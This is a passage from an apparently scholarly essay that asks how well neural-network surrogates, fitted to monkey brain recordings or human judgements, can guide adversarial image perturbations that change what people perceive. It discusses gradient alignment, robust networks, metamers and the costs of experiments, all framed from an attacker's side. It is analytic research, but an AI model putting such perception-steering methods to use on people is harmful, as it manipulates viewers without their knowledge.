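They then took the 50 most reliable measurement points in each area and found the image change to which each model's predictions were most sensitive. These changes were nearly perpendicular between ordinary models, with cosines near zero. The brain has only one true most sensitive direction for a given set of responses, so the models' directions cannot all be close to it. If all 14 directions were exactly perpendicular, the squares of their cosines with the true direction could sum to at most 1, so a typical α could be at most 1/√14, or about 0.27.

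That limit still allows every model to have an α of 0.1, which would be very useful to an attacker. Different classifiers also have nearly perpendicular gradients, yet attacks transfer between them. The result therefore rules out a close match for most ordinary fitted models but doesn't show that their gradients are useless.

Models built on adversarially trained networks had more similar directions, and their perturbations made recognisable changes. For example, they raised the predicted response of the face area by making parts of the picture more face-like. McNeal and Ratan Murty take this as evidence that robust models are closer to the brain. But all their robust models were versions of ResNet-50 with the same learning rule, which could explain some of the similarity. The researchers present the images as predictions for future experiments and have not yet tested them on people.

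### Whether brain data improve the gradient

Fitting only the final weights leaves a network's features unchanged, so a stronger approach is to change the features too. *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2023) did this with monkey data and reports better agreement with human behaviour and greater robustness. Both results are encouraging for an attacker, especially the second, since perturbations from robust networks have changed people's answers far more than those from ordinary ones. Neither result measures α, however, and a network can agree with people about which photographs are difficult but still have the wrong gradient at each one.

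Fel and colleagues trained networks' gradients directly to match maps made by people. The maps came from an online game in which players clicked on the parts of nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures that they considered important for recognising the object. The method, called the neural harmonizer, penalises the network during training when its gradient emphasises different parts of the picture from the human map. It compares the two at several resolutions, so the network has to match both the general region and the finer detail. For one vision transformer, agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the agreement between groups of people, and its ImageNet accuracy also improved.

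The maps show where people look for evidence, but not how to change the pixels there. A map may mark a dog's face as important without showing whether brightening or darkening a given pixel would make it look more like a cat's. Even an attacker who knew the exact size of ∇p at every pixel, but none of the signs, would have to guess the signs, and random guesses would give an average cosine of zero with ∇p.

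A map could instead reduce the search space, as the saliency maps in PriSM do for Square Attack. If a tenth of the pixels contained the whole gradient, a random change confined to them would need a tenth of the trials, about 236,000 per condition instead of 2.4 million. Harmonised networks may also have better gradients in ways the maps don't capture. As more of an object became visible, the harmonised transformer's accuracy improved in a more human-like way, although it was not trained to do this. Fel and colleagues did not test perturbations made with these networks on people.

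Their survey of 84 networks is also a reason for caution about choosing the most accurate classifier as a surrogate. Agreement with the human maps reached 38% for DenseNet-121 and then declined as ImageNet accuracy improved. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network in the comparison, reached only 22%.

The strongest evidence against relying on brain-prediction scores comes from model metamers, images that look different but produce nearly the same activity at some stage of a network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) changed random noise until a chosen stage of a network responded as it did to a photograph, then asked people to put the result into one of 16 categories. People recognised metamers from early stages but performed close to chance on those from the latest stages of ordinary networks,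 even though the networks still classified those images as the original object.

Perturbations test which changes the network responds to, while metamers show which changes leave its response the same. If people respond to a change that the network does not, part of the viewer's gradient is orthogonal to every change the network can detect, which lowers α. Metamers are only indirect evidence about α, because they can be very far from the original photograph and α depends on what happens close to it.

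Across 26 vision models, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how recognisable a model's metamers were to people and how well the model predicted responses in any of four areas of monkey visual cortex. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, but among adversarially trained models, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Modelling the first stage of a network on V1 did not give the rest of the network human-like responses. That network was about as robust as one designed to avoid sampling errors when it shrinks images, but people found its metamers much harder to recognise.

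Robust networks also don't necessarily score better as models of the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from monkey V4 and IT and found no improvement over ordinary networks. This is consistent with the greater effect their perturbations have on people, because similarity to the brain across a broad set of images is different from similarity of gradients at one image. An attacker who chose a surrogate by its similarity across many images could easily miss a better one.

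Other networks may be a more useful guide. Feather and colleagues found a strong correlation between how well people recognise a network's metamers and how well other networks do. An attacker could use this to discard surrogates with unusual features before running any human trials. No one has tested whether the same screening would find networks with a higher α.

### Models fitted to people's choices

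An attacker can also fit a surrogate to behaviour instead of brain data. In a 2020 *PNAS* paper, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan fitted a model to people's choices, trained an adversary against the model and then used the adversary to steer new participants. Most of the learning therefore took place on the surrogate, as in a transfer attack. But their success is only weak evidence about α for images, because the experiments concern decisions rather than perception, and a model has far fewer quantities to learn from a sequence of choices than from the pixels of a photograph.

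The digit experiment by Wei and colleagues is closer to perception. Training networks on many people's answers improved their predictions for ambiguous digits by about 20 percentage points, and further training on one person's answers added about 5 points, so most of the improvement came from people other than the eventual target. An attacker may therefore need fewer trials per viewer than the single-viewer budget suggests, because one set of trials can support attacks on many viewers. However, a shared surrogate may miss weaknesses specific to one person. Reznik and colleagues raise the possibility that such weaknesses exist and that experiments miss them because targeting one observer is so difficult.

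*MAME* proposes an adaptive search for human metamers that uses people's perceptual feedback instead of the internal access that Feather and colleagues needed for networks. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues in which robust networks controlled neurons in monkeys better than ordinary networks did. That comparison did not test whether training the networks on brain data helps.

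The missing experiment would train a copy of one network on neural recordings, then use the original and the copy to make perturbations of the same length for the same photographs. If the original shifted people's answers from 50% to 55% and the brain-trained copy shifted them to 57%, the copy's alignment would be 40% higher, and confirming each step would take about half as many trials. Telling 55% from 57% with 80% power would take about 9,700 trials per version. At Reznik and colleagues' pace and rate of pay, the whole comparison would take about 32 hours of participants' time and cost less than $400.
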